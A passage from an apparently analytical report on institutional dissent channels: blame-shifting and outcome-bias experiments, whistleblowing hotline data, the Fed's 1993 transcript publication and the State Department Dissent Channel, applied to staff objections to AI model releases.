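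A dictator who chose the unequal split himself lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment. If he delegated the choice to a partner who picked the same split, he lost only 1.31 points and the partner lost 3.96. Dictators delegated 17% of the time when nobody could punish them and 56% of the time when somebody could, which suggests they expected this. In a ten-round version, players kept punishing dictators less if they delegated, and delegation became more common.

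The threat of punishment did more than move blame around. It also made unfair outcomes less common. Counting choices by both dictators and partners, 80% of groups ended with the unequal split when punishment was impossible and 39% when it was possible. The rate was almost the same, 38%, in a version where dictators faced punishment and could not delegate. The opportunity to shift blame therefore did not cancel the benefit of the threat in this game, though each figure comes from only 30 to 40 groups. Bartling and Fischbacher also cite an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which delegation led to more unfair splits.

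The players mostly punished whoever made the final choice. A dictator who left the decision to a die lost 2.98 points when the result was bad, more than twice as much as when he had left it to another person. If observers of a company think the same way, an executive could escape much of the blame by letting a review panel rule on an objection. He would escape less of it if he heard the objection and overruled it himself, because the final choice would still be his.

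In Oexl and Grossman (2012), the intermediary could choose only between two unfair outcomes. Players still punished the intermediary more, and the dictator less, than when the dictator chose directly. A panel that could set conditions for a release but not stop it might similarly shield an executive from blame.

Using other people to deflect blame can also backfire. In *Shifting blame*, Garofalo and Rott had either the decision-maker or a spokesperson announce an unfair division. When blame could be shifted, recipients punished both the decision-maker and the spokesperson more often and more heavily if the spokesperson made the announcement. The researchers attributed this to how the spokespersons delivered the news.

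None of these games included a player who warned the dictator beforehand, so they do not show whether a written warning on file would have increased the punishment, or whether a polite written reply would have reduced it.

### Judging a decision by how it turned out

Investigators usually read an objection after they know what happened, which changes how they judge the decision. Baron and Hershey showed this effect in 1988 with 20 students who rated medical decisions. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated part of the study with 692 people online, after publicly registering their hypotheses. Participants read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition who could have an operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but kills 8% of patients. Either he or his physician decided to go ahead. Some participants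 then read that the operation had succeeded, and others read that it had failed.

On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated the decision at 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a failure, although the choice and the known risk were the same. The effect was large, at *d* = 1.10 when the physician had decided and 0.77 when the patient had. It also appeared among the 44 participants who said outcomes should not count (*d* = 0.64). These effects were larger than in the original study, but the original participants saw both outcomes, and some remembered and repeated their earlier ratings.

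An executive who sensibly overrules a weak objection can therefore expect harsh treatment if the release goes wrong. The opposite mistake, which gets less attention, is to credit an executive who ignored a sound warning and got lucky, and to see the objector as someone who worries too much. Companies could reduce both errors by asking reviewers to judge the objection and the reply before anyone knows how the release turned out. Outcomes still provide some evidence, however, because a failed release may reveal that the company had misjudged its risks, whereas participants in the experiment knew the exact risk of the operation.

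### Being heard and then ignored

People may value being heard even when it cannot change the decision. Lind, Kanfer and Earley tested this in 1990 by setting students a work target. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter fixed the target, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still thought it fairer than those who never spoke did.

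When staff say that a dissent channel treats them fairly, that is therefore only weak evidence that it affects decisions. The finding also gives managers a reason to hold hearings for show. But the students spoke in only one session. An employee has much more opportunity to notice when several objections have no effect, and may then stop objecting.

### How far the results carry over

Most participants in these experiments were students with little to gain or lose. The groups choosing a pilot received 9 euros each and a chance at a music voucher. In the delegation games, a point was worth about $2.40. Some studies used more experienced people, such as the advertising staff and the forecasters. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) studied fast-advancing middle managers over a longer period. But even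 these participants did not risk their careers by disagreeing.

The experiments probably make dissent look more useful than it is in a workplace. A student who prefers a different pilot has no reason to hide it, so the experiments measure the effects of disagreement after someone voices it, but not how often an evaluator would keep quiet to protect her job. The effect of higher stakes on decision-makers is harder to predict, since an executive with a lot to lose might examine an objection more carefully or fight it harder. Tetlock and Mellers, in a chapter on intelligence analysis for the National Academies, recommend testing accountability rules in controlled field trials before relying on them.

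The experiments described here also do not isolate the effect of putting an objection on record. *Listing and Structuring of Discussion Content* comes closest, finding that participants faced with a hidden profile were more likely to identify the best and worst options if they listed and organised all the information. That supports writing the evidence down, but the participants made the lists for their own decisions, and nobody kept the lists to hold them to account. A direct test would give every decision-maker the same objection. For a random half, the experimenters would file the objection with the decision and tell the decision-makers that someone will read the file later. They would then compare how many good and bad projects each half approves.

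## Data on whistleblowing, hotlines and published disagreement

Records from real organisations can't replace such an experiment, but they come from people with careers to protect. The largest datasets cover company hotlines, employees who reported misconduct, and the committee that sets US interest rates, whose members learned in 1993 that the public would be able to read what they had said in private.

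### Why more reports can mean fewer lawsuits

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, found that firms whose staff used internal hotlines more tended to have fewer lawsuits and government fines, and to pay smaller amounts. They analysed nearly two million hotline reports at more than 1,000 listed US firms. In a 2018 draft of the study, a firm one standard deviation higher in hotline use had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less in settlements over three years.

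The number of reports a firm receives depends on how many problems it has and how many of them staff are willing to report. Suppose two firms each have 100 problems a year. Staff at the first report 60, which leaves 40 that could end in court. Staff at the second report 20, which leaves 80, so the firm with more reports is in less danger. But a third firm with 300 problems, whose staff report one in five, would receive the same number of reports as the first and have 240 problems that management knows nothing about.

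In *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), Stubben and Welch interpret a high count of internal reports as a sign that management is trying to deal with problems early. Many executives apparently disagree. Writing for NAVEX Global (2018), the hotline provider that supplied the data, they said compliance officers had told them of leadership teams whose goal was to have no reports. A firm can easily reach that goal by not telling staff about the hotline.

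The correlation doesn't prove that hotlines prevent lawsuits. Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower hotlines* quotes Stubben and Welch's finding that firms use their hotlines less if they are growing fast, show signs of manipulated earnings, or have weak governance and weak internal controls. Those weaknesses could cause lawsuits by themselves. Firms that use their hotlines more are also older and more profitable. Researchers can adjust for the differences they measure, but probably not for everything that makes a firm well managed. U4, an anti-corruption research centre, nevertheless cites the study as evidence that an effective internal system benefits the organisation. A stronger test would be to advertise the hotline at a random half of a firm's sites and compare the outcomes with those at the other half.

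The effect of a hotline may also depend on what management does with the reports. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire*, a 2023 article in the Journal of Business Economics, tested whistleblowing systems in a laboratory because field evidence is scarce. The experiment covered the case in which firms punish misconduct mildly and hesitantly, which the article describes as usual in practice. The article warns that a hotline can then make a firm look compliant while misconduct is common.

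Few hotline reports resemble an evaluator's objection to a release. The largest share concerns human resources, Welch told the compliance writer Tom Fox, whose *Report on whistleblower reporting* summarises the findings. Welch wrote in Security Magazine that reports from people who had learned of a problem second-hand were more credible and more valuable than firms tend to assume. An engineer at an AI company who hears from a colleague that a test was cut short may therefore be worth listening to.

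### Who reports and what happens to them

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large US companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission. Financial rewards seem to matter, since employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers, and 14% in other industries.

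Of the employees whose names became known, 82% said their company had fired them, pushed them into resigning or significantly changed their duties. This is a small and unusual group. The study includes only large frauds that somebody uncovered, so it would leave out employees who raised a problem quietly and saw it fixed.

Surveys of whole workforces include those quieter cases, but their results vary widely. *Whistling While They Work*, an Australian research project on public servants, published its findings in 2008. In its first large survey, about 22% of those who had reported wrongdoing said managers or colleagues had treated them badly for it. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American association, found a rate of 79% among US employees who reported misconduct in 2020, up from 44% three years earlier.

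Much of this gap probably comes from the questions. A survey that counts being ignored or left out of decisions will find more retaliation than one that asks about serious mistreatment. Both also rely on respondents' own explanations, and a bad performance review after a report may have had another cause. Surveys of current staff can also undercount retaliation because they miss people who have left, including anyone dismissed for reporting. A company therefore can't take either figure as an estimate of its own rate, though even the lower one would make a cautious employee hesitate to report.

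People's stated intentions to report wrongdoing are a poor guide to whether they report it. The meta-analysis *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) combined 26 samples with 18,781 people. It found that characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing correlated more strongly with intentions to report than with actual reporting. Features of the workplace seemed to predict retaliation best. A survey asking an AI company's staff whether they would use a dissent channel may therefore look much more encouraging than the company's records of actual use.

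Findings about fraud apply only partly to disputes of judgement. Employees uncover frauds because they see things outsiders can't, as does an evaluator who knows how little time her team spent on a test. But a dispute about how good a test needs to be may have no provable answer, which makes it hard to reward objectors for being right, as the healthcare rules do, or to count how many objections an inquiry confirmed.

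It is unclear whether retaliation would be more or less common in a dispute about judgement. The evaluator accuses nobody of a crime, so her manager has less reason to want revenge. But the company pays her for her judgement, so a manager who sincerely thinks her objection was foolish may give her a lower rating, and neither she nor an outsider could easily distinguish this from retaliation.

### What is known about AI company staff

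Very little systematic evidence exists on whether staff at AI companies know about their internal channels or trust them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) lists companies' answers to a questionnaire. Every company whose answer is listed said it protects people who report in good faith without being certain of a violation. These answers are evidence of what companies promise, but staff may not have read the policies or may not believe them.

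AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in AI, says its conversations with current and former staff provide evidence that many employees of these companies don't know, understand or trust their internal systems. One person expected subtle, indirect consequences for using an official channel rather than dismissal, and this kind of retaliation is the hardest to measure with surveys. People who talk to a whistleblowing organisation are more likely than their colleagues to have had a bad experience, so the interviews can show that distrust exists but not how common it is.

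AIWI and Coventry University have been running an anonymous survey of staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover concerns that staff could raise, what stops them from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and which channels exist. AIWI had posted no results on the survey's page by June 2026. To protect respondents, the survey doesn't require them to name their employer, and AIWI won't compare companies. The combined results could therefore hide differences between a good channel at one company and a bad one at another. Staff who volunteer to respond may also be unusually worried or unusually loyal.

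Executives are unlikely to be a good substitute source. HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* describes a survey of 2,400 executives and employees at businesses that use AI, most of whom presumably don't work on developing it. Of the executives, 90% believed that staff were comfortable raising concerns about AI, but the survey's headline finding was that employees keep quiet about harmful errors.

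### How much disagreement formal dissent misses

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has much better data on disagreement than any AI company. Its Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) meets about eight times a year to set interest rates. When all seats are filled, seven governors based in Washington and the presidents of 12 regional banks join the discussion, but only 12 of these 19 people vote at a time. Votes against the chair's proposal are recorded, and transcripts preserve what each person said before the vote.

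Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, used meeting transcripts to compare what members said with how they voted between 1989 and 1997. Dissents made up 7.5% of official votes. In the discussion, voting members opposed the chair's proposed interest rate 11.8% of the time, and members without a vote did so 19.3% of the time. (These are corrected figures; the original article put them at 28% and 34%.) Meade suggests that members may disagree aloud and then vote yes because they think the difference is too small to justify a dissent, worry that many dissents would weaken the institution, or speak up mainly to influence later meetings.

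Data covering a longer period show a wider gap. *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) coded 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. Members recommended something other than the final decision 22% of the time but dissented in only 7% of formal votes. The pattern seems to persist. In December 2025, two members voted against a rate cut, but members' anonymous projections suggested that six opposed it, according to *The Fed's Silent Dissenters* (Advisor Perspectives, 2025).

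An AI company that counts only formal objections would probably miss most disagreement too. Its staff have less protection than Fed governors, who serve terms of up to 14 years.

Whether voicing disagreement changes the outcome is harder to establish. The University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed makes decisions* (2025) reports that the chair's preferred rate change passes almost one-for-one into the decision, while other members' preferences have only a weak effect. Iaryczower and colleagues note that the chair's proposal usually reflects the majority view in the discussion. The weak effect may therefore understate the influence of dissent, because a chair who adjusts his proposal after listening to colleagues would appear to get his way every time.

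### What happened when the transcripts became public

Fed staff had taped the committee's meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes. Most members believed that staff erased the tapes and kept no other record. In October 1993, while the Fed was under pressure from Congress, members learned that typed transcripts had survived. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and later extended this to future meetings. The chair, Alan Greenspan, had warned Congress that publication would reduce debate to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

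The change created a natural experiment because it surprised most members and was unrelated to how well they had been deliberating. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, compared meetings before and after it, using a sample of 72 held under Greenspan between 1989 and 1997. Members became less likely to voice disagreement with him after the change. An earlier version of the study, Meade and Stasavage (2004), found this for both the interest rate and the committee's stated leaning about future rate changes.

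The main weakness is that other things changed around 1993. The economy was recovering, which may have left less to disagree about, and new governors with more academic backgrounds joined.

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, tried to get around this by comparing members who had little experience at the Fed with veterans at the same meetings. This comparison removes anything that affected everyone equally, such as the state of the economy. They followed the 19 members serving when the news broke, from four years before to four years after. They expected publication to affect the less experienced members most, because those members had more to gain or lose from outsiders' opinions.

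Each meeting had a discussion of the economy, for which members prepared in advance, followed by a more spontaneous debate about what to do. The table gives the changes for both parts of the meeting. The newcomer columns show how much more a new member's behaviour changed than that of a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed, as a percentage of the average before publication. Changes that are not significant at the 5% level appear as "unclear".

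| After November 1993 | Economy: all members | Economy: newcomers' extra change | Policy: all members | Policy: newcomers' extra change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words spoken | unclear | unclear | +30% | unclear |
| Separate statements | unclear | unclear | −16% | −34% |
| Questions | unclear | unclear | −29% | −52% |
| Numbers cited | +53% | +48% | +45% | +78% |

In the discussion of the economy, newcomers brought more data and covered a wider range of topics than before, relative to veterans. Hansen and colleagues take this as a sign that newcomers prepared more thoroughly. In the policy debate, newcomers asked fewer questions, kept to fewer topics and were more likely to go along with the chair. Members in general made fewer but longer speeches, so the debate became more like a series of prepared statements.

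The evidence for better preparation is indirect, because members could quote more figures just to impress future readers. The evidence for conformity is weaker than the headline result suggests. Hansen and colleagues used the topics each speaker discussed to estimate the chance that the speaker was not dissenting. For newcomers, this chance rose by only 3.5% relative to veterans, and for members as a whole it hardly changed. When they applied the newcomer comparison to Meade and Stasavage's data on dissent, the result was in the same direction but was not statistically significant. The wider pattern of changes does seem to come from publication, because they found almost no significant differences when they repeated the analysis as if the news had broken in October 1990.

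Hansen and colleagues also compared the two effects, and conclude that the gain from preparation was at least as large as the loss from conformity. After publication, colleagues, especially Greenspan, were more likely to bring up in the second discussion the topics that newcomers had raised in the first. This supports the view that newcomers had more useful things to say, although taking up a topic does not necessarily lead colleagues to set a better interest rate.

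Iaryczower and colleagues study the quality of the recommendations directly. In a simple comparison of the periods before and after 1993, they too find that disagreement with the chair fell, by about 10 percentage points for governors and 4 for regional presidents. They then built a statistical model in which each meeting occurs in either a boom or a recession, and members see only imperfect signs of which it is. In the model, publication makes recommendations worse in booms, better in recessions, and more accurate overall. Members who lean towards high or low rates hide that leaning to look like impartial experts, which brings their advice closer to what the economy needs.

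On this account, advice can improve while disagreement falls, so a fall in dissent doesn't by itself show that publication did harm. But nobody knows the right interest rate for each meeting. The model estimates it partly from economic forecasts and partly from the members' recommendations. If members agreed more because they were copying each other, some of that agreement might be counted as accuracy. The results also suggest that publication had a drawback. Regional presidents paid more attention to unemployment in their own districts once outsiders could read their remarks, and in the model this is associated with more errors.

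Some of the debate could also have moved to private meetings beforehand, as Swank and colleagues' theory predicts. Hansen and colleagues doubt that this explains their findings, because federal rules discourage the whole committee from meeting informally and the results were stronger when they looked only at regional presidents, who work outside Washington and have fewer chances to talk to the chair in private. But they can't rule out one-to-one conversations. Greenspan used to visit each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. These visits might partly explain why governors' open disagreement fell more than presidents' did, although Iaryczower and colleagues attribute the difference to governors' greater concern for their reputations.

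### What this implies for publishing objections to AI releases

Publication could make objections to AI releases rarer but more accurate. Whether this lowers the total cost depends on how much the objection rates change. In the earlier worked example, staff objected to 60% of defective models and 15% of sound ones, and the total cost was 395. If publication makes staff check their evidence more carefully, and they then object to 50% of defective models and 5% of sound ones, the cost falls to 345, even though they raise fewer than half as many objections. If publication only makes staff nervous, and the rates fall to 40% and 10%, the cost rises to 430.

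With those figures, the total rises by 4 for each percentage-point drop in the share of defective models that staff flag, and falls by 9 for each percentage-point drop in the share of sound models they object to. Publication is therefore worthwhile if the drop in the false alarm rate is more than four-ninths of the drop in the rate of correct warnings. If failures were much worse than the example assumes, losing correct warnings would matter more and publication would be harder to justify.

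The Fed's experience probably understates how many objections an AI company would lose. Committee members take turns speaking at every meeting, so a silent member is conspicuous, whereas there is no record when an evaluator decides not to write a memo. The chair also can't dismiss a colleague for disagreeing, but an evaluator's managers control her pay and her job. Staff at AI companies are likely to react more like the Fed's newcomers than its veterans, and perhaps more strongly.

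Publishing the Fed's two discussions seemed to help most where members had prepared in advance and to do most harm where they had to respond to each other. A company might therefore publish its evaluators' written assessments, including any objections, and keep their discussion of them private. The 1993 change doesn't show whether this would work, because the Fed published both parts of the meeting.

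A five-year delay in publication, like the Fed's, lets readers judge an objection after the consequences are known, but most AI models are out of use long before then, so the objection would come too late to warn their users. Robert Hetzel, formerly of the Richmond Fed, considers the delay too long even for the Fed and wants earlier publication to make the FOMC more accountable (Koroes, 2026, *Ex-Richmond Fed official calls for greater FOMC transparency*). Publishing an objection on the day of a model's release would inform users, but it would also give managers a stronger reason to keep objections from being written down.

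Companies could instead publish statistics without the objections themselves. In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, calls for figures on how often staff use internal channels and how the company handled each case. Such figures expose individuals much less, at least in a company large enough that readers can't work out who they are. But the hotline data show how easily readers could misinterpret the figures. If customers and regulators treat a high number of objections as a sign of danger, executives will want zero objections, and they can achieve that by making staff reluctant to object.

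## The US State Department's Dissent Channel

The State Department's Dissent Channel is a reporting channel, so staff can expect a reply but not a ruling. Staff have used it for more than 50 years, and their messages give some idea of what a duty to reply can achieve.

### The rules

The U.S. Department of State's *2 FAM 070 Dissent Channel* (1998), a chapter of its Foreign Affairs Manual, allowed US citizens employed by the department, the Agency for International Development (USAID) or two smaller agencies to use the channel, but not contractors, retirees or foreign staff. Messages had to concern a substantive question of foreign policy. Reports of fraud or lawbreaking went to the inspector general, and most complaints about management did not qualify.

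Staff were supposed to try ordinary channels first, but they didn't need anyone's approval to send a message. An ambassador who received a message had to transmit it promptly, and doing so did not imply agreement. Messages went to the Policy Planning Staff, an office that works directly for the Secretary of State. That office could reject messages that did not meet the criteria. It sent copies of the rest to the Secretary, three other senior officials and the chair of the Open Forum, a staff group that promotes alternative views.

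The office had two working days to acknowledge a message. The chair of the Open Forum had to clear the substantive reply, which was normally due within 30 to 60 working days, a range the Congressional Research Service still gave in 2017. That is six to twelve weeks, so the upper limit is longer than the 60 days that POGO and others mention. An AI company that copied these deadlines would often answer objections to a model after releasing it.

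Anyone who revealed an author's name or the contents of a message to unauthorised people faced discipline. Anyone who retaliated also faced discipline, with penalties from a reprimand to dismissal and, in rare cases, prosecution. Managers could not mention use of the channel negatively in a performance evaluation or mark someone down for the judgments in a message. On paper, the rule about judgments protected an author even if the manager sincerely thought the objection was foolish.

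### Origin and use

The Vietnam War and a leaked letter led the State Department to create the Dissent Channel. In November 1970, more than 50 diplomats signed a letter opposing the invasion of Cambodia, and it reached the press. According to *The State Department Dissent Channel*, a 2023 history by Berndt and Holzer, President Nixon called a senior official in the middle of the night to demand that the department fire them. The department kept them on. In February 1971, it gave staff the right to submit a dissenting statement, and in November it issued instructions for doing so. The Open Forum objected that the instructions did not require anyone to act on a dissent. The department formally created the channel in April 1972 and made the Policy Planning Staff responsible for replies.

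The Dissent Channel was meant both to inform the Secretary of State and to keep dissent out of the newspapers. *The State of Dissent in the Foreign Service*, by the American Foreign Service Association (AFSA), the diplomats' union and professional body, describes the second purpose. POGO reports that William Macomber, the official who led the reforms, said of dissent that "we want to keep it in the house". A message that stayed secret served that purpose even if it changed nothing.

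Staff have never used the channel much. Berndt and Holzer count 404 messages in the department's retired files, an average of almost nine a year between 1972 and 2017. Use peaked in 1977, under President Carter, at 28, 30 or 33 messages, depending on the source. POGO attributes part of the surge in those years to one person. The Foreign Service Journal (2011), AFSA's magazine, gives a low of two messages in 2000. It also reports that about 50 of the first 200 messages dealt with general topics such as housing allowances, so the totals overstate the number of objections to foreign policy.

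Staff may seldom use the channel because they are afraid to or because they don't need it. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Dissent in the Foreign Service*, an article from the early 1980s, found that use had dropped to five cables a year under President Reagan and that many officers said they were afraid to send one. The department's director general, Alfred Atherton, replied that the decline might be a sign of success. Decades later, former senior officials similarly told POGO that staff may write fewer messages because they feel free to disagree less formally.

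Several former diplomats told the Project On Government Oversight that they preferred to try to win over their bosses and colleagues first, even if that was slow. One called the Dissent Channel the "nuclear option". Colleagues may think that someone who uses it has failed to persuade people in the normal way or wants attention. Joseph Cassidy, a former diplomat, advised a colleague to use the channel only for the most important issue of her career. Staff who follow this advice save their messages for disputes in which their superiors have already committed to a position, and those disputes are probably the hardest to win.

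### What followed the best-known messages

The first famous dissent message was sent in April 1971, before the formal procedure existed. Archer Blood, who headed the US consulate in Dhaka, let members of his staff telegraph Washington to urge action against the Pakistani army's violence in what is now Bangladesh. Policy did not change, though Berndt and Holzer credit the telegram with winning support inside the department and helping to create the channel. The administration recalled Blood, and he never became an ambassador.

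He did win recognition, though most of it came decades later. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2017), the Secretary of State presided, apparently with some embarrassment, at a ceremony honouring him. One of the telegram's signers served as ambassador to Bangladesh in the 1980s, and in 2015 the US embassy gave the Bangladeshi government an official copy. Historians have used the telegram as evidence against Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, notably Gary Bass in his 2013 book *The Blood Telegram*.

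Thomas Boyatt, who was in charge of Cyprus policy, wrote a memo in 1974 objecting to what he saw as the US government's failure to prevent a foreseeable disaster there. A coup backed by Greece had led to a Turkish invasion and thousands of deaths. Boyatt described the judgments behind American policy as "divorced from reality", according to POGO. When a House committee subpoenaed the memo in 1975, Secretary of State Kissinger argued that handing it over would harm diplomats who had written in confidence. The committee settled for a document that mixed Boyatt's text with other material to disguise which parts were his.

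Fifty-one State Department officials called for military strikes against the Syrian government in a 2016 memo, which leaked. Secretary of State John Kerry met several of them, and press reports suggested that he sympathised with their arguments. President Obama did not order the strikes. Persuading the recipient of a dissent memo achieves little if someone else makes the decision, and the Secretary of State can only advise on questions of war. The department later reportedly gave Congress the text without the signers' names.

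In early 2017, more than 1,000 employees signed the largest message, an objection to President Trump's ban on travel from several mainly Muslim countries. It also leaked, and the White House press secretary, Sean Spicer, said that the signers should support the programme or leave. Its main author, Bethany Milton, told POGO that she never felt anyone had retaliated against her, though she knew of one person who she believed had suffered retaliation and who retired quietly. The administration rewrote the ban only after judges had blocked it, and the Supreme Court upheld a later version in 2018. A message with 1,000 signatures is closer to a petition than to expert advice. The Secretary can see from it how widespread the opposition is, but signatures after the first few add little evidence about whether the policy is wrong.

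In July 2021, as American troops were leaving Afghanistan, 23 staff at the US embassy in Kabul sent a cable to Secretary of State Antony Blinken. The Wall Street Journal reported the following month that they had warned of a Taliban advance and a collapse of the Afghan forces, and had urged the government to speed up evacuations. The White House announced flights for Afghans who had worked with the United States one day after the date of the cable. That is too soon for the cable to have caused the decision, but the cable could have affected how quickly officials carried it out. Kabul fell on 15 August, 23 working days after the cable, so a reply could have met the shortest normal deadline and still come too late.

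The House Foreign Affairs Committee, under its Republican chairman Michael McCaul, subpoenaed the cable as evidence in 2023. Blinken resisted on much the same grounds as Kissinger and offered a summary instead. He let the committee's leaders read the text, with the names removed, only after McCaul threatened to hold him in contempt. The department then agreed to show it to other members.

Staff began sending dissent messages about the war in Gaza within weeks of its start in October 2023. The New York Times reported at least three that autumn. Axios described a memo in which 100 department and USAID employees accused President Biden of spreading misinformation and Israel of committing war crimes. Secretary of State Blinken told staff he was listening. The United States kept supplying Israel with weapons, and in December it vetoed a UN Security Council resolution demanding an immediate ceasefire.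 Several officials resigned in protest over the war. The messages may stay secret for decades, so outsiders can't yet judge whether they influenced smaller decisions, such as how hard to press for aid deliveries.

None of these messages clearly changed the policy its authors opposed. But they are a poor sample of the channel's work. Messages tend to become famous because somebody leaked them or a disaster followed, and most of these messages concerned decisions a president was already committed to.

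Some of the less publicised messages had more effect. In 2013, the diplomat David Holmes objected that the department had split responsibility for Afghanistan and Pakistan in a confusing way. According to an award citation reported by POGO, his message led the department's leaders to reconsider the arrangement. The Obama administration reportedly planned to close the special office he had criticised, and the Trump administration did so. In 2017, the security specialist Elzar Camper proposed stricter vetting of visa applicants. The department's leaders did not engage with his main points, but his own bureau used some of his recommendations in discussions with the National Security Council. Both messages concerned how the department did its work, which its leaders could change without asking a president to reverse himself. Two cases cannot establish a rule, but they suggest that a reporting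 channel is most likely to succeed with objections of this kind.

### Retaliation

The ban on reprisals has not prevented them. In 1978, a State Department board found that an ambassador had retaliated against Arthur Purcell, a labour officer in Australia who had sent inconvenient messages about the Australian government, and that the retaliation had pushed him into retirement. The board removed several poor ratings from Purcell's file but did not punish the ambassador, who stayed in office for another three years. In 1994, Jean Kennedy Smith, the ambassador to Ireland, retaliated against two subordinates who had dissented over a visa for Gerry Adams, the president of Sinn Féin. The inspector general upheld their complaint and the Secretary of State reprimanded her, but she kept her job.

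These cases come from POGO, which could not establish how common retaliation is. The inspector general does not track whether retaliation complaints involve the channel. His office told POGO that it had not substantiated the two most recent formal allegations, from 2014 and 2015. Retaliation is also easy to hide. The department dismisses officers who are not promoted within a set time, and promotion depends on good assignments, which are made through an opaque process. A manager can seriously damage an officer's career by quietly recommending someone else, without writing anything negative in an evaluation.

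### Two assessments of the channel

POGO's study covered the State Department, USAID, the Energy Department, NASA, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Food and Drug Administration's drug-review centre. Investigators examined agency and court records, interviewed former civil servants and political appointees, and obtained unpublished information from three agencies. They found that staff rarely used most of the channels, that many thought them a waste of time and feared retaliation, and that there were few public success stories. At the State Department, replies often did not address the merits of an objection. Cassidy, who had challenged the embassy's political strategy in Iraq about five years after the invasion, could not recall any formal reply. Much later he heard informally that his message had merit, but not enough to stop a policy already under way.

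POGO recommended that Congress extend whistleblower protection to policy dissent, protect staff who take such disagreements to Congress, and oversee how managers respond. It also argued for anonymity, independent channel administrators, and incentives such as awards for using a channel well. The study is limited because people with a grievance have more reason to talk to a watchdog than people whose message quietly helped. POGO also acknowledged that it lacked the information to judge how well the channels met the standards it considered important, such as training, clear policies and commitment from leaders.

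Berndt and Holzer, writing in AFSA's magazine, judge the channel more favourably. They argue that messages have often contributed to policy discussions or prompted reviews, that the department has sometimes adapted a policy or changed its timetable as a result, and that some messages influenced how leaders thought about the same problem years later. Berndt is a historian at the department, and Holzer had overseen the channel as deputy director of the Policy Planning Staff. They know much more about its work than POGO could, but they are assessing their own employer's channel.

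They name no recent message that changed a policy, because the recent files are still classified. They also count the channel's long life and continued use as part of its success, but a channel can last for decades because it is easy to maintain and makes leaders look open-minded. AFSA's magazine itself was less positive in 2017, when it reported that only a handful of the hundreds of messages had affected policy.

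The two assessments conflict less than they seem to, because POGO looked mainly for visible changes in policy and found few, while Berndt and Holzer also count meetings, reviews and minor adjustments as influence. If even a handful of the roughly 400 messages improved a decision about war or sanctions, the channel was probably worth the few replies a year it requires. A channel with that record would still be a very weak safeguard against any particular bad decision, and an AI company could not rely on a similar one to stop a dangerous release.

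### The channel in 2025 and 2026

The channel still formally exists, and the State Department's current manual, in a chapter with revisions from November 2025, allows staff to use it "without fear of pressure or penalty". Messages are exempt from the review that staff need before making public statements on the department's business. Since April 2025, however, the department has marked the manual's entries on the Policy Planning Staff and the Open Forum as under review. Those two bodies ran and monitored the channel, so it is unclear whether anyone independent of the department's leaders still checks the replies.

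In March 2025, ten officers from the State Department and USAID sent a cable through the Dissent Channel opposing the dismantling of USAID. The administration dismantled the agency anyway, but The Foreign Service Journal (2026) credits the officers with prompting congressional inquiries and closer scrutiny inside the government. This claim comes from the American Foreign Service Association, which publishes the journal and gave the officers an award for constructive dissent.

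Other evidence suggests that candour has become riskier. AFSA's *Trust is Gone* (2026) reports a survey of 1,061 serving diplomats in August and September 2026. Some respondents said that embassy reports had to match Washington's political views and that unwelcome news went unreported. In October, The Steady State (2026), a group of former national security officials, asked the inspector general to investigate news reports that officials had asked candidates for promotion how they had voted. The department denies this, but even false reports could discourage staff from speaking candidly.

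None of this measures use of the channel, for which no figures from 2025 or 2026 are public. The survey respondents chose to take part, and AFSA is campaigning to recover the bargaining rights it has lost under this administration. If staff are sending fewer messages, fear is a likely explanation, but so is a belief that this administration will not change course. More messages would not prove that staff felt safe, since people who already expect to lose their jobs risk less by objecting.

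### Who the record protects and who it exposes

A dissent message can eventually vindicate its author, but that may take longer than a career. The department released Boyatt's memo after more than 30 years, and only because the National Security Archive, a private research group, had won a lawsuit. Boyatt had refused to give the memo to Congress or the press because he thought a leak would turn managers against his dissent and those of others. He later wrote that this decision had haunted him.

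The same secrecy protects the official who overrules a message. Because of the lawsuit, the department must release messages more than 25 years old, but by then the official has usually retired. If he expects the message to stay secret that long, fear of blame gives him almost no reason to take more care. Leaks and subpoenas can expose him much sooner, but he cannot know in advance which messages will come out.

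Making messages public sooner would risk making them less candid. Chas Freeman, a former ambassador to Saudi Arabia, told POGO that people won't write the truth if they are afraid it will come out. Berndt and Holzer likewise argue that secrecy allows more candour, and that leaked messages can be used for political attacks on their authors or readers. Removing the authors' names, as the department did for Congress with the Syria memo and the Kabul cable, protects them but not the official who read the message.

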